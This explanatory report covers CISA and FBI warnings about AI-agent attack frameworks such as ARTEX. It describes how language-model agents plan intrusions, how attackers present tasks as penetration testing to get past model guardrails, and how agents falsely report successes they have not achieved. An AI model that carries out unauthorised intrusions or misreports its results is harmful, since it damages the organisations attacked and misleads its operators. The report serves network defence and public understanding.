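# CISA and FBI guidance on AI-driven attack frameworks, December 2026

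## What CISA and the FBI published, and the terms they use

Between 13 November and 5 December 2026, two US government agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), published three warnings about attackers who use AI to automate break-ins to computer networks. One of the agencies also started a 90-day campaign to help organisations prepare. The warnings concern what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks, meaning software in which AI agents plan and carry out stages of a network intrusion. An agent here is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that has a goal and a set of tools. It repeatedly acts, reads the result and chooses its next step, with little human help.

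Most of the warnings concern one framework, ARTEX. Its developer released it in July 2026 as open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. The developer intended it for penetration testing, which means finding a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission, but the software also runs without that permission.

The main message of CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is that the frameworks don't change the flaws attackers target or the methods they use, which the advisories call "tactics, techniques, and procedures". The frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more ways into each one. Security staff will therefore have heard most of the advice before, such as putting fewer systems on the internet, installing updates promptly and rehearsing for a break-in, but CISA wants it done immediately.

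### What each agency does

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the government's civilian cyber defence agency. It helps federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, hospitals, banks) protect their networks and recover after an attack, but it does not pursue attackers.

In its cyber strategy, the FBI describes its job under a presidential directive as leading the "threat response" to significant incidents, which means investigating, collecting evidence, looking for other targets of the same attackers and seeking ways to disrupt them. The two agencies' publications reflect their different roles. The FBI's texts contain many traces from investigations, while CISA's is a short checklist for people who run networks.

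### The documents in order

The FBI published first, on Friday 13 November, in a flash, its format for short technical notices to network defenders. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) covers only ARTEX. It explains what the software does and names the industries attackers have used it against. A table lists what the attackers did at each stage, with references to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The flash also includes indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an IP address or a file name, that suggest an attacker was present. Anyone may share the flash. The FBI addressed it to organisations in general, especially those with applications open to the internet, self-service portals, cloud systems or links to partners and suppliers.

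CISA's alert is dated Monday 30 November, but subscribers received it by email on the morning of Tuesday 1 December, so some coverage uses the later date. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reported that the agency confirmed the attacks on Tuesday. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to the text. CISA named five frameworks (ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI) and said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, other levels of government and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were involved. The rest of the alert lists actions under three headings: reduce exposure, improve detection, and write and practise incident response plans. For technical detail, CISA referred readers to the FBI flash, Canadian and British government warnings,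 and blog posts by Google and Microsoft.

On the same Monday, 30 November, the FBI launched Countershift, which is a campaign and not an advisory. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, reported that day that it would run until 1 March. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, and Jones (2026), in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*, both published on 1 December, also give Monday as the launch day. Readers may also see the campaign dated 1 December, the day the FBI's director, Kash Patel, posted about it on X, as Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.

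Countershift offers help to anyone who wants it, including the largest companies, family businesses, utilities, banks, county governments and police departments. All 55 FBI field offices take part, and CISA and the National Security Agency contribute expertise. The help covers six areas, including stopping automated break-ins and keeping services running during an attack. Caputo says most businesses deal with their local FBI office only after an attack, and that the bureau wants that contact to happen sooner. Otto says the campaign builds on Operation Winter Shield, a similar FBI effort that focused on Chinese threats.

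The last document, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), is a public service announcement from Saturday 5 December. The FBI addressed it to the same kinds of organisation as the flash, in nearly the same words, although the format suggests a general audience. It asked them to read the two texts together. The announcement adds about a hundred IP addresses from which attackers had operated, signs that help to tell ARTEX from other automated tools, and a much longer set of recommendations than CISA's.

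The guidance is not binding. CISA provided its alert "for informational purposes only", and the FBI uses the words "encourages" and "recommends". The FBI announcement does say at one point that an internal AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices "must" be unable to make payments without a person's approval, but this appears in a section of tips and carries no penalty. Federal civilian agencies are legally required to install certain updates under a separate CISA directive, which the alert only links to.

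The advice is voluntary, but John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that organisations may have to answer for how they respond to such warnings, and that some may dislike the warnings for this reason.

### From one tool to a class of tools

The FBI's November text was about ARTEX. Its December text, published three weeks later, covered "ARTEX and other SI frameworks" and called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. SI stands for "super intelligence" and here means AI. CISA had already taken this wider view five days before the FBI's December text, when it named five frameworks. The wider scope matters because some ARTEX attacks leave the word "artex" in the victim's records, and a security team that searched only for that word would miss an intruder who used Cairn or had renamed things.

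The list of targets also changed. The FBI listed ten sectors in the flash, including finance, government, energy, healthcare and the legal industry. The announcement refers to several critical infrastructure sectors, "including government and law enforcement". Police forces are part of government, so the FBI's wording leaves unclear whether law enforcement is a new kind of victim or a more precise description of attacks that the first list already covered. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no agency that attackers had targeted and announced no arrests.

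The FBI dated the use of ARTEX from "at least August 2026" in the flash, and the AI-driven campaigns from "at least October 2026" in the announcement. The dates most likely differ because they are based on different evidence. The August date covers every known campaign with ARTEX, whereas the announcement is an update on recent attacks, which probably began in October. The two dates do not contradict each other, because "at least" allows for an earlier start. Since ARTEX is one of these frameworks, August is the better answer to how long attackers have been using them. News reports can blur the distinction. For example, the sentence about August in Skinner's article on the December announcement comes from the November flash.

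### Why the agencies write "super intelligence"

The FBI and CISA use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. In the technology industry, the term usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The agencies' wording follows from an executive order that President Donald Trump issued on 29 September 2026. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) told federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports, public statements and other documents that are not laws. The White House said the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

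The order renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" but kept the existing definition in federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are, so organisations will have to deal with both terms for the same systems. Giella found both terms on State Department and Department of Energy pages in early December.

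All three warnings came after the order and use the new term. The FBI flash, for example, refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents". Despite the name, an "SI-enabled attack" is an attack carried out with the help of a language model, often an inexpensive one. The flash reports that on the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations investigators could examine, the most common models came from the Flash family of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers favoured these models partly because they are cheap.

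### The stages of an intrusion

Both agencies describe attacks in stages, and most of their advice aims at a particular stage. An invented example makes them easier to follow.

The permit office of Alder County has forty employees. Residents apply for building permits on a website, the portal, which runs on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. Behind that server are the staff's laptops, a file server with residents' records, and a directory server, which lists the accounts and what each one may open. Email and backups are in the county's tenant, its own separate area within a shared cloud service. Every night a small program copies new permit applications from the portal to the cloud, logging in with a key stored in a file on the portal server. That key is a machine credential, which is a key, token or password that a program, rather than a person, uses to log in. Dana, the office's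 only administrator, has privileged access, which means control of an account that can change a system or reach most of its data.

During **reconnaissance**, the attacker examines Alder County's systems from outside and notes which ones respond, what software they run and which seem neglected. This work is repetitive, so it suits a machine. In one case in the FBI's table, the attackers sent more than 500 requests to guess the addresses of hidden pages on a website. At Alder, the attacker finds a test copy of the portal that a contractor built two years ago and nobody took down.

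**Entry.** The attacker gets in through a software flaw or with a working login. Sometimes the flaw is a zero-day, which attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. In Alder's case, the test copy still has the administrator password that the contractor chose, which is easy to guess. The FBI's list of ways in includes weak administrator passwords, leaked logins, passwords left readable in a web page's code, and access through a partner organisation that the victim trusts.

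A **foothold** is something an attacker leaves behind so they can return if their original way in closes, for example because somebody changes a password. It may be a small program on the server that accepts commands from outside. The FBI also saw attackers add their own credentials to applications the victim already used, which is harder to spot because no new program appears.

**Privilege.** The test copy shares a server with the real portal, and the attacker finds the nightly copying program's key there. The program only needs permission to add files to one folder, but whoever set it up gave it control of the whole tenant because that was quicker. With the key, the attacker can create an administrator account and do whatever Dana can do in the cloud. The FBI wrote that some intrusions took less than three hours, measured from the first targeting of an organisation to this point, not to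 the theft of data.

**Movement.** The attacker goes from machine to machine towards whatever is worth having, usually after a second round of reconnaissance, now from inside. The FBI's table includes an intruder who listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory, and a check for Windows machines that lacked a certain security product. At Alder, the attacker finds Dana's office password in an old backup, uses it to log in to the file server and then tries the directory server. Movement can fail. In attacks that the FBI recorded, security software on the victims' machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that control accounts.

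**Theft.** The attacker copies the residents' records out of the network. The advisories call this exfiltration. An attacker who wants a ransom may also lock or delete the originals.

Real intrusions are less orderly than this example. An attacker with a stolen administrator password skips several steps, and an agent that fails at one stage may return to an earlier one and try another route. But the FBI described something close to the example in December, when it wrote that AI-driven attacks rapidly link several minor misconfigurations until they add up to administrative control. A forgotten test site, a weak password and a key with too many permissions would each be a low priority for a busy administrator.

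Dana could have removed any of the three beforehand. Once the attacker is inside, she needs containment, which means cutting off the attacker's access. She could revoke the stolen key, for example, or isolate the portal server from the rest of the network. Revoking the key does little if the attacker has already created another administrator account. She would then also have to find and disable that account while residents are still trying to apply for permits.

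## How agentic offensive frameworks work and how they spread

Attackers and penetration testers have had automated tools for decades. A vulnerability scanner, for example, can check thousands of computers for known flaws and list what it finds. A person then has to read the list, decide which flaw looks promising, choose another tool to exploit it, read the result and decide what to do next. In an agentic offensive framework, a language model does most of the reading and deciding.

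Attackers have also used language models more simply, asking a chatbot for a piece of code or a convincing email and doing the rest themselves. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* reported that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from this kind of prompting to agents.

### From a goal to a break-in

An attack starts when an operator types a goal in ordinary language. The framework's planner splits the goal into steps. The framework then runs security tools, reads their output and picks the next move, and can do so against many targets in parallel, as The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explains. In ARTEX, several agents share the work. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, describes them as specialists in different hacking tasks.

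Suppose the operator wants administrator control of Alder County's cloud tenant. The planner's first task is to find out what the county has on the internet. An agent runs a scanner, which returns a dozen addresses, and the model picks out one that looks like a forgotten test copy of the permit portal. The planner adds a task for that address. A second agent tries a known software flaw on the test copy and fails because the contractor had installed the update that fixes it. The error message goes back to the model, which proposes trying the administrator login page instead. An easy password works there.

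On the server, the agent finds the key that the nightly copying program uses. The framework records it, and another agent tests what it gives access to. The FBI saw attackers' agents do this with stolen cloud credentials, using automatic checks that took less than a second to determine what each credential allowed. Some of these checks were trial requests that revealed whether an action would succeed without carrying it out. At Alder, the key gives access to everything, so the planner can drop the rest of its list and target the tenant directly. Other agents may be doing the same to forty more counties.

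ARTEX usually begins with a quick scan, tries simple openings such as exposed or stolen passwords, and then moves towards databases, mailboxes and other stores of sensitive information, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). The steps are simple, but the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and every result, including an error message, helps guide the next one.

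The FBI found ARTEX especially good at breaking into systems at the edge of an organisation, such as supplier portals, old services, employee apps and software that departments had set up on their own. This is probably because human attackers have limited time and spend it on the main website, whereas agents can check everything.

The agents also make mistakes. Researchers at the security company Check Point examined the control panels of ARTEX operators and found agents that failed at their tasks or reported successes that had not happened, as Poireault (2026) noted in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. A false success can waste a lot of work because the planner bases later steps on it. If an agent wrongly reports that it has Dana's password, other agents will try to log in with it until enough failures show that something is wrong.

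All of this runs on a server that the attacker controls. Victims won't find a copy of ARTEX on their own machines (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026). But they can find the traffic that the agents sent and anything the agents left behind.

### What the human still does

The FBI wrote that ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes attackers who set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote of operations that run "with minimal human intervention", as quoted in Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

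The Hacker News reported in December that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The FBI's phrase makes an exception for setting the objective, and an objective such as "get into this bank" includes the choice of target. In all of the accounts, then, a person decides whom to attack. The degree of oversight is harder to determine, because an operator who watches the control panel all afternoon and steps in twice has both overseen the run and had minimal interaction with it. How closely operators watch probably varies a lot, and an operator with forty targets can't watch each one as closely as an operator with one.

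People also have to do work outside the run. They rent a server, install the framework, connect it to a language model and pay for the model's use. They check the results that matter, because agents report successes that didn't happen, and decide whether to sell the stolen data, demand a ransom or pass the data to a government.

Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines and services, found ARTEX and Cyber Strike AI together on 70 servers. According to Poireault, Censys researcher Silas Cutler took this as a sign that operators use several frameworks side by side.

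"Autonomous" fairly describes how the frameworks carry out many steps of an intrusion, but it is misleading for the campaign as a whole. CISA's more careful definition refers to software that automates "stages" of offensive activity.

### The five tools CISA named

Besides ARTEX, CISA named Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Greig describes all five as AI-backed penetration testing platforms. News reports often call the last two HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI.

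Attackers were abusing agentic offensive frameworks before ARTEX. The Hacker News reported on attackers' use of HexStrike in September 2025, more than a year before CISA's alert. It then reported on Cyber Strike AI in March 2026, Cairn in October and PentAGI in November. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in early October 2026, although the FBI traces its malicious use to August.

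These are the dates of news reports, and attackers may well have started earlier. For example, PentAGI and Cairn were running on servers open to the internet before June 2026.

ARTEX is the newest of the group and by far the most widespread, according to a count that The Hacker News published in December. The researchers applied the same method to each framework over the same months. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because they began counting in June and missed earlier installations of PentAGI and Cairn. The count covers ARTEX from its start, since it did not exist before July.

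CISA named five tools as examples, and others exist. Censys found a similar tool, RedAmon, on some of the servers that ran ARTEX. Attackers also combine the named tools. India's Computer Emergency Response Team reported on 4 November that a group it calls Crafty Falcon had used ARTEX, PentAGI and Cyber Strike AI against financial and cryptocurrency businesses.

### The models behind the frameworks

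ARTEX is ordinary software, written in the programming language Go, with no language model of its own. It sends text to an external model and acts on the reply. The operator chooses the model, and the FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options.

This separation makes the framework hard to disable from the outside. If Anthropic or OpenAI notices an attacker and closes the account, the attacker can connect ARTEX to another company's model. If attackers run a model on their own hardware, no provider can block their access. The operator can also improve ARTEX just by connecting a better model, without changing the framework's code.

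DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the FBI's findings partly because they are cheap. Price matters more here than in ordinary chatbot use because the framework calls the model at every turn of the loop, including turns that lead nowhere, and repeats this for every target. Even so, Check Point's researchers found large-scale attacks that cost their operators just a few hundred dollars, according to Poireault.

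The FBI gave two other reasons why attackers preferred the Flash models. It judged them capable enough for the work, and it could see no guardrails when an attacker presented the task as penetration testing. Guardrails are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. They are hard to apply to penetration testing because a legitimate tester and a criminal ask for the same steps, and only the tester has the system owner's consent. The model usually cannot check whether an operator has that consent. Some developers respond with stricter checks, which inconvenience honest testers.

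The finding has a bias that is hard to measure. Investigators could only examine installations they could get into, and these may belong to less careful operators, who might also be the most likely to pick a cheap model. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the South Korean campaign, in which CrowdStrike found that the attackers had used Claude alongside ARTEX.

Some attackers don't pay for the models they use. Greig reported that Amazon described China-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services on a large scale, then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more. The owner of a stolen key may first learn of the theft from an unexpected bill.

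Censys also found that 43 ARTEX servers, only about 3% of its count, ran gateway or reseller software for language models. A gateway passes requests from many users to one or more models, and a reseller charges for this. These servers suggest that some operators manage or trade access to models.

### ARTEX's release, removal and copies

A developer who writes in Chinese under the username Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in July 2026. Greig dates the release to August, but the FBI, Poireault and TechSpot all give July. The *Wall Street Journal* identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Autumn-27 also maintains an earlier security tool, ScopeSentry, which finds an organisation's systems and scans them for flaws.

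Within ten weeks, ARTEX had roughly 1,500 to 2,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. That is a respectable number for a specialist tool, but far from exceptional.

On 8 October, after the first reports of abuse, the developer removed the code from GitHub and left a statement. The developer wrote that malicious actors had misused the tool, denied any connection with the attacks, and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". ARTEX would become closed source, so the public could no longer read or copy the code, and the developer would stop updating it.

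By then, many people had copies, which they could change or republish. An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original was removed. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, around ten times as many as the original had collected in its first ten weeks, and other users had made more than 6,900 forks, or separate copies, of it. On 20 November, a new fork appeared about every two minutes, according to The Hacker News.

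Some forks have other names, such as ScopeWeaver. Poireault and The Hacker News also list ARTEX PRO, a paid version, among the forks, though its name could suggest that it is the developer's own closed-source successor. The security company ReversingLabs has analysed 184 builds that operators made from 11 forks.

Cox asked people who host copies why they keep them online. One host, who uses the name Racem, did not dispute the harm the FBI had described, but said deleting the copy would take away a maintained version and its fixes, "not the capability". Another was Jiwoo Jung, the chief technology officer of an AI marketing company. On 3 November, a user told Jung publicly that someone had attacked their service with ARTEX and asked him to take the project down, or restrict it until it had safeguards. Jung refused. He referred the user to the project's terms, which permit only authorised use,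 and suggested working with law enforcement, which the user had already contacted.

Defenders have used open-source attack tools such as Metasploit for decades to test their own networks, and state-backed attackers have long used the same tools. Jung said that defenders need to understand tools like ARTEX to recognise them.

Racem is right that removing a single copy would achieve little when thousands exist, but the argument is weaker for all the copies together. Somebody who wants to try ARTEX today can get a maintained English version from a popular website instead of relying on a file that a stranger saved in September. The fixes also help everyone who runs the software, including criminals. The translation did find users. Among the ARTEX installations whose page title the researchers could read, 19% had an English interface, 80% a Chinese one and about 1% a Korean one. Some of those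 who chose English might have managed with the Chinese original, but probably not all.

Terms that permit only authorised use do not deter someone already willing to commit a crime. They mostly help protect the person hosting the code.

### Counting the consoles

Each ARTEX installation has a console, a web page where the operator instructs the agents and follows their progress. If the operator doesn't restrict access to this page, anyone who scans the internet can see it, so outsiders can use these scans to estimate how widely the software has spread.

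The FBI wrote that researchers had found over 1,600 exposed consoles as of early November, but did not name the researchers in that sentence. Greig credited Censys, but Lake (2026) gave the Censys figure as 1,465 in *ARTEX*. Check Point, which published on the same day, 5 November, counted 1,608 live consoles, so the FBI probably meant Check Point's figure.

The much larger number, 8,427, comes from the security firm Intezer. Its researchers searched records that the company Validin had gathered by crawling the internet between 1 June and 24 November. They looked for the icon that a browser shows in the tab of an ARTEX console. Every build, including the English translation and the renamed forks, has the same icon, so the method finds copies that no longer use the name ARTEX.

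| Count | Period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, in Poireault | Published 5 November | Servers with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Consoles live at the time of the research | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | All systems found to have hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | Every address that had an exposed console at any time | 8,427 |
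| Intezer, in The Hacker News | Final week of the data | Addresses with a console online that week | About 4,200 |

The Censys figure of about 1,500 in the first row counts consoles online around one date, whereas the 8,427 in the fourth row is a running total that includes consoles that had disappeared long before, so the difference between them is not three weeks' growth. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, and only 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. The fairest comparison is between the 1,608 live consoles in early November and the roughly 4,200 in the final week. That still points to rapid growth, but the methods differ, and a count over a whole week will include more consoles than a count at a single moment.

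None of these numbers is a count of attackers. Researchers install ARTEX to study it, and red teams (people hired by an organisation to test its defences by attacking it) use it for its official purpose. One operator can also run many consoles. About 650 of the 1,465 servers that Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving around 815 that looked distinct. Intezer counted internet addresses, so an operator who moved to a new server appears twice.

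Censys found other software it classes as a threat on 155 of the servers running ARTEX, or 10.6%. This included other AI attack frameworks and programs for controlling hacked computers. The figure can't be used to estimate how many operators are criminals, because red teams also use some of these programs and attackers may keep ARTEX on a separate server from their other tools.

Other errors make the counts too low. Consoles behind a firewall or on a private network don't appear in any scan, which is why the FBI thought the true total was likely much higher. An operator who replaces the icon would also escape Intezer's method, so the counts are most likely to miss the attackers who take the most trouble to hide.

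Of the 8,427 consoles Intezer counted, 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the removal on 8 October. Researchers saw fewer than ten new consoles a week in August and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. The Hacker News wrote that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down but that the opposite happened.

The removal clearly didn't stop the spread, but the numbers don't show that it caused the increase. They imply that 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, or only about forty that month. Unless July was much busier, which is unlikely for a newly released tool, nearly all the others appeared in September and the first week of October, at an average of well over a hundred a week. ARTEX was therefore already spreading more than ten times as fast as it had in August by the time its developer withdrew it.

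Three reports also came out at around the same time. CrowdStrike published its findings on South Korea in early October, on 21 October Microsoft linked ARTEX to a large attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise, and the FBI issued its flash on 13 November. Potential attackers could learn from each report that the tool worked, and researchers had a reason to install and test it. With the English translation, people who don't read Chinese could use it too. Some of the new consoles must belong to defenders responding to the news.

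Removing the original ARTEX from GitHub can't have slowed its spread much, because a replacement was available the same day. ARTEX might have spread even faster if the original had stayed up and its developer had kept improving it, but there is no way to check. A removal in August, when there were a few dozen consoles and hardly any publicity, would have had a better chance of slowing the spread, but nobody had publicly reported any abuse by then.

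## The reported attacks on US government agencies

### CISA's claim

CISA's alert has one sentence about attacks on American organisations. CISA wrote that, as of November 2026, it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving the frameworks in the United States. It listed the victims as civilian agencies of the federal executive branch; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; and critical infrastructure organisations.

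The agency gave no number, named no victims and gave no date more specific than "November". As The Hacker News pointed out, it also didn't distinguish attempts from break-ins, and the difference can be large with tools that try everything. In an October campaign that CrowdStrike traced to a Chinese group, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them.

CISA's wording suggests that some attackers gained access. The first sentence of the alert refers to "intrusions", and the agency says it "responded", which seems unlikely if there were only a few failed logins. But federal law defines an incident broadly enough to include an imminent threat to a system, so the word "incident" alone doesn't show that attackers gained access.

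CISA also didn't say how the incidents divide among the three groups, so attackers could have hit mostly local governments or mostly federal agencies. CISA would not give Greig the federal number, and the FBI named no victims and gave no count in its December announcement. When Reuters asked that week about specific breaches, CISA declined to comment and the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

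There are ordinary reasons for withholding these details. Victims may be less willing to call for help if their names end up in the press, and intruders can learn from published details that they have been noticed. CISA is also well placed to make the claim because it works directly with victims. The claim is fairly modest, since a dozen confirmed cases would probably justify the word "numerous". But outsiders can't tell whether there were a dozen cases or several hundred, so the alert is good evidence that these attacks happen but not of how common they are.

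### The federal breaches of autumn 2026

Right after reporting CISA's claim on 1 December, Greig listed nine federal bodies that had disclosed breaches in recent weeks. These breaches are not necessarily CISA's "numerous incidents", because Greig did not write that frameworks played a part in all of them, and several of the bodies probably fall outside CISA's federal group. The courts aren't part of the executive branch, and the Defense Department isn't a civilian agency. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, are probably outside the group too, because CISA's authority over federal networks has exceptions for intelligence agencies.

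The previous week, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) had given a similar list with a few more details. The table below gives the date each breach became public, which may be weeks after the attackers got in.

| Body | What became public, and when | Known loss or disruption | Link to a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and ODNI | 24 November: breach of an unclassified system for analysing public information | Some unclassified information; a disruption | ARTEX, according to unnamed officials |
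| FBI | By 23 November: breach involving the National Crime Information Center | Not public | ARTEX likely, according to unnamed officials and outside experts |
| Agriculture | November: a cyber incident | Outages in the systems that pay farmers | ARTEX likely, according to unnamed officials and outside experts |
| Treasury (FinCEN) | 24 November: unauthorised access to some systems | Some services offline; no evidence that attackers breached the main databases | None reported |
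| Justice | By 25 November: attack on its firearms bureau | An outage or data breach | None in Greig's lists; The Record named Qilin ransomware |
| Defense | By 25 November: a data breach | Sensitive data on 3 million people, according to ABC News | None in Greig's lists |
| Transportation | 14 October: a cyberattack | An outage or data breach | None in Greig's lists |
| Federal bankruptcy courts | October: a cyberattack | An outage | None in Greig's lists |

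### The three breaches linked to ARTEX

The public evidence linking ARTEX to the attacks in the first three rows comes mostly from *The New York Times*. On 4 December, the newspaper reported that US officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks, and that the hackers had used ARTEX. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the officials, AI had most likely allowed several intrusions in quick succession. The *Times* said it was unclear how significant the breaches were.

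The officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the spy agencies' system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports produced with AI tools. They were less sure about the attacks on the FBI and the Agriculture Department, for which some officials and experts said only that China-linked hackers with ARTEX were the likely culprits.

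**The CIA and ODNI.** The breached system handles open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public and commercial material such as news, satellite images and paid data feeds. A person familiar with the breach told Starks that it had caused a disruption but that the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, was reportedly another victim (Bureau of AI, *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, 2026).

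Unclassified data can still be useful to a foreign government. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder who sees what analysts are searching for learns what the United States cares about and what it is missing. He also said such networks are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet. ARTEX is good at attacking targets like that, although other attackers would find them convenient too.

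Reports of ARTEX's role came out with the news of the breach. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted that, as of the next day, neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed that role, and nobody had published how the attackers got in or any indicators of compromise. The breach became public eleven days after the FBI's flash on ARTEX, but the attackers may have been inside before the FBI sent it, so the timing doesn't show that the spy agencies ignored the warning.

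**The FBI** has had two breaches in recent months. The second involved the National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to look up fugitives, among other things. Patel declined to discuss the breach while the investigation continued, and President Trump told Fox News it was "not good". What the attackers saw or copied is not public. The breach may be why the FBI added law enforcement to its list of targets on 5 December, but the bureau did not mention the breach when it did so.

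**The Agriculture Department** had outages in the online systems it uses to pay farmers. It is hard to tell much about an intruder's aims from an outage alone, because attackers can shut a system down, and so can the victim's own staff when they disconnect machines to keep an attacker out.

The *New York Post* called the use of ARTEX in all three attacks a major sign of China's involvement, according to Inquisitr. This claim has some support, since a Chinese engineer wrote the tool and Microsoft has said that state-aligned Chinese groups, including Salt Typhoon, use it. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the *Times* that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool.

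By late November, however, anyone could download ARTEX in English, and thousands of consoles were online. A Russian ransomware group or a student could have used it. The tool therefore makes a Chinese attacker somewhat more likely, but it isn't enough on its own to attribute the attacks to China. The reasoning could also be circular if one investigator suspects China because ARTEX seems to have been used, and another suspects ARTEX because the attacker seems to be Chinese. The officials may well have separate evidence for each, since they grew more confident as they investigated, but they have not published it. China routinely denies such accusations.

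Of these three cases, the FBI and Agriculture breaches best fit CISA's federal civilian group. Both may be among its "numerous incidents", but CISA has not confirmed this for either.

### Breaches with another explanation, or with none

The Record linked the Justice Department case, an attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, to the ransomware group Qilin. Investigators can usually tell from a ransomware name who demanded money or which program locked the files, but they learn less about how the attackers got in. A ransomware group could use ARTEX to break in and then run its own software. Greig's lists contain no sign that this happened, so for now the case belongs with the attacks that have another explanation.

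The Treasury breach hit the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On the evening of 24 November, a notice on its filing website announced "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN took some systems offline as a precaution but kept the website running. *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agency asked banks to use a hotline if they needed to get a suspicious activity report to law enforcement, and gave filers until 30 December.

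A FinCEN spokesperson told Greig that investigators had no evidence of a breach of the two most important databases, one containing the banks' reports and the other recording who really owns companies. CISA and the FBI are both helping with the investigation, so CISA has "responded" to this incident. But the incident counts towards CISA's claim only if the attackers used a framework, and nobody has publicly said that they did.

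No one has claimed the FinCEN attack. Greig recalled that Chinese state-backed groups had breached the Treasury in 2024 and 2025, and that US prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals over the first breach, in which the hackers reached the computer of then Treasury secretary Janet Yellen. ThreatRoundup's *FinCEN Pulls Systems Offline After Hackers Get In* (2026) rightly treats this history as context, since no public evidence ties those groups to the new attack. Because hackers had already breached the Treasury twice before ARTEX existed, the timing of the autumn 2026 breach is weak evidence that ARTEX was involved.

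The same caution applies to the Defense, Transportation and bankruptcy court breaches, which Greig listed but connected with the frameworks only by their timing. Starks also counted an incident at the National Security Agency among the recent intrusions. However, one of the November technology outages hit that agency, and Skinner reported that officials attributed most of those outages to technical problems.

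State and local victims are harder to name. The Record reported on 20 November that a cyber incident had affected the IT systems of the West Virginia Legislature. The legislature fits CISA's second group and the incident happened in the right month, but that isn't enough to link it to a framework. Many smaller victims may never find out what attacked them, because a forensic investigation costs money and keeps the server out of use. A county with one administrator usually wants its permit portal working again.

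### The College Board

One victim outside government, the College Board, has publicly linked an intrusion to an attack framework. The College Board is the non-profit that runs the SAT, an admission exam for American universities. On Friday 27 November, it announced unauthorised activity in its systems. The intruders had reached those used to create accounts and apply for financial aid, which requires detailed information about a family's finances.

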